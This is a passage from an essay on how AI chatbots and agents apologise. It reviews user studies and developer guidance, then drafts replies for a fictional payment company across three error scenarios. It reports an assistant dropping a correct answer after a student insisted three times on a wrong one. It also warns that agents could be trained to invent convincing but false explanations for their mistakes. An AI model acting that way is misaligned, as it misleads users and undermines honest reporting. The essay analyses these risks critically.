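Across all 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they liked having an explanation, while 61% of those who chose a rote one liked its brevity. But when the chatbot explained its assumption in the stereotype case by citing biases in its training data, some participants thought it was shifting the blame.

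These results are more useful for deciding how a chatbot should apologize than whether it should. Every reply contained an apology, so we do not know how many people would have preferred a plain correction. Some participants complained of unnecessary detail, which suggests that at least a few would have. Participants were also judging mistakes the chatbot had made with somebody else, and Alice thanked the chatbot whichever reply they chose.

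A preference for explanations also gives companies an incentive to train agents to explain their mistakes. The explanations in the study were true because the researchers had made up the stories. A real agent often cannot say why it misread a number, but it can easily invent a reason. A developer that trained its models on what users like might end up with agents that give convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

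### Apologies and returning students

A second study, *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), collected the chat histories of 36 American undergraduates, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers sorted a sample of messages into 42 types, one of which was apologies by ChatGPT, and had a language model label the rest. They then checked whether the mix of messages in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT in the next.

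Apologies were the strongest positive predictor of how much a student interacted with ChatGPT the following week. An increase of one standard deviation in the apologies a student received in a week predicted about 31 more interactions the next week, with the other types held constant. The next strongest predictor, asking ChatGPT to help apply a theory, predicted about 18 more. Ammari and colleagues call the mechanism "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right, which they think goes beyond the value of the corrected answer.

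This does not show that the apologies brought the students back. A student with a difficult assignment may use ChatGPT heavily for two weeks, running into many errors and receiving many apologies. The researchers acknowledge that measuring use a week later does not rule this out. In a separate analysis, apologies did not significantly predict how many weeks students kept using ChatGPT. With only 36 students, a few heavy users could also have greatly influenced the results.

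A further problem is that the researchers gave each message a single label, so an apology that came with a correct answer counted the same as one that came with nothing. In one exchange, a student pointed out that ChatGPT had called three statements true but given the total as two. ChatGPT apologized and corrected the total, and the student thanked it. In a 91-turn conversation, ChatGPT apologized in 15 turns but never produced working code, and the student gave up. Ammari and colleagues conclude that the frequency of apologies is a poor target for designers, and that students stay when an acknowledgment comes with a correction.

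Students may also want a system that sometimes keeps its answer when they object. In one long session, a student insisted on a wrong answer until ChatGPT had reversed itself three times and accepted it. When the same student later insisted three times on another error, ChatGPT did not change its answer. A company that measured only how agreeable its chatbot seemed might prefer the first response, but the student learned something true only from the second.

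### Liking an apology and being misled by it

Neither study shows that people who like a chatbot's apology have been deceived by it. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study gave low ratings when asked how far chatbots control and are responsible for what they do, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Asked to explain, 39% said that chatbots are only programs that cannot act by themselves, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them.

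More surprisingly, people who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology. The researchers suggest that warm wording may matter more to users who do not believe they are talking to anyone. These people evidently preferred the empathic apology without needing to think the chatbot meant it, which gives some support to the make-believe reading.

But what people say about chatbots in a questionnaire may not match what they do in a conversation. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Live with AI*, looked more closely at the same students' logs, where the phrase "I apologize" occurs in 415 messages. Students often became more polite after ChatGPT made an error. After several wrong answers and an apology, one of them patiently asked the question again and then reassured ChatGPT that "there is no issue tho". We can't tell from the log whether the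 student was sincere, joking or simply polite.

The students were good at questioning ChatGPT's answers, but they never asked what the system was or whether it could remember earlier conversations. These questions matter when a chatbot promises to do better. A user could know that the chatbot feels no regret and still wrongly believe that it will avoid the same mistake next week. A disclaimer saying "I am an AI and have no emotions" would not correct that belief.

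Neither study measured the harm that worries Kureha most. Researchers could measure it by giving people the facts of version C in three forms: with an apology from the agent, an apology from the company, or no apology. They would then ask who was at fault, who should pay, and whether participants would complain to the company. If the agent's apology made people like the agent more but didn't change those answers, Kureha's objection would be much weaker.

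### Guidance from developers

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This favors a plain admission over groveling. But taking ownership can mean either admitting an error or answering for it, and a payment agent can do the first much more easily.

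OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions told the models not to flatter users or change their position merely to agree with them. A model that followed this rule would not admit to an error just because the user was angry. The rule does not settle whether the model may write "I'm sorry" and keep its answer, as many models do.

Magnus and colleagues consider having designers stop chatbots from using "I" altogether, so that the chatbots can't produce anything that looks like a personal apology. They accept that there may be good practical reasons for apologetic wording, especially if later chatbots can credibly signal that they won't repeat an error. Even then, they say, users should know that they are dealing with a chatbot and who is responsible when it fails.

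### Replies for the three versions

A deployer can follow most of this advice by having its agent state what happened, why, who is responsible and what will happen next. In the drafts below, the deployer is an imaginary company called Marlow. "We" means Marlow, "the payment agent" means the software, and "I" is not used. The drafts assume that Marlow has approved the wording and the refunds.

When the woman first complains, the agent may not know which version it is in. Its first reply should therefore neither apologize for the hold nor defend it:

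> Your $900 deposit did not go out by 5 pm because the payment agent held it. Marlow is responsible for the hold. We are comparing the account number you gave us with the one the agent checked, and will tell you by 6 pm what we find. Your money is still in your account.

An apology at this stage would be a guess, and in version A it might mislead her about whether the account was safe.

**Version A: the account was fraudulent**

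> We held your $900 deposit because the receiving account had several fraud reports against it. Its bank has now confirmed that the account is fraudulent, so please do not send money to it by any other means. It was your money and your decision, and we stopped the payment without asking you first. Marlow is responsible for that. You can cancel the payment here, or call this number to review the evidence with us.

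This reply acknowledges that Marlow overruled her, but it doesn't apologize for the hold, which was justified. It also avoids the word "sorry". "We are sorry that someone tried to cheat you" would be harmless sympathy in most settings, but here a hurried reader might take it as regret for stopping the payment. The warning comes early because it is the part she most needs to act on. If Marlow had time to ask her before the deadline and should have done so, the reply should also apologize for not asking.

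**Version B: the account was honest, and the evidence justified the hold**

> We held your deposit because the receiving account was two days old and the name on it did not match your landlord's. The account turned out to be genuine. We are sorry that you lost the flat. We would hold the payment again on the same evidence, but you were entitled to expect it on time and it did not arrive. Marlow is responsible for the hold and will refund your $150 application fee by Friday. If you like, we will write to the landlord to explain that the delay was not your fault.

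Here "sorry" expresses only sympathy for the loss of the flat. It doesn't refer to the hold, and in the next sentence Marlow openly stands by its decision. Without that sentence, she might think Marlow had admitted a mistake and promised not to repeat it. "We apologize for the hold" would mean that, and it would be false. Because the sympathy comes from "we", somebody at Marlow should know about her case and be able to stand behind that sympathy. If nobody does, "We know that this cost you the flat" is more honest.

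The refund does not depend on any fault, and the letter to the landlord might do her more good than the money.

**Version C: the agent misread the number**

> You gave us an account number ending in 4417. The payment agent checked 4471 instead and held your deposit because that account was flagged. This was our mistake, and because of it you lost the flat and your $150 application fee. We apologize. Marlow is responsible for what the agent does. We will refund the fee by Friday, and the agent now compares the two numbers before it holds a payment. If you have had other losses and reply to this message, a member of our payments team will call you.

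This is the only reply that contains "We apologize", because only in this version can Marlow truthfully admit what happened, that it was wrong, and that Marlow is responsible. The reply explains how the wrong number led to the hold but not why the agent misread it, because only the first is in the records. It mentions the new check because, in this draft, Marlow has already added it. If the engineers have only discussed adding one, that sentence has to be cut.

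The reply leaves out "I'm so sorry" and any description of how frustrated she must feel. She has lost a flat, and such phrases cannot mean much to her from a system that writes the same words to a user whose answer had one wrong digit. Some users do like them, and they need not deceive anyone. If someone from the payments team calls her to say he is sorry, she can judge his apology for herself.
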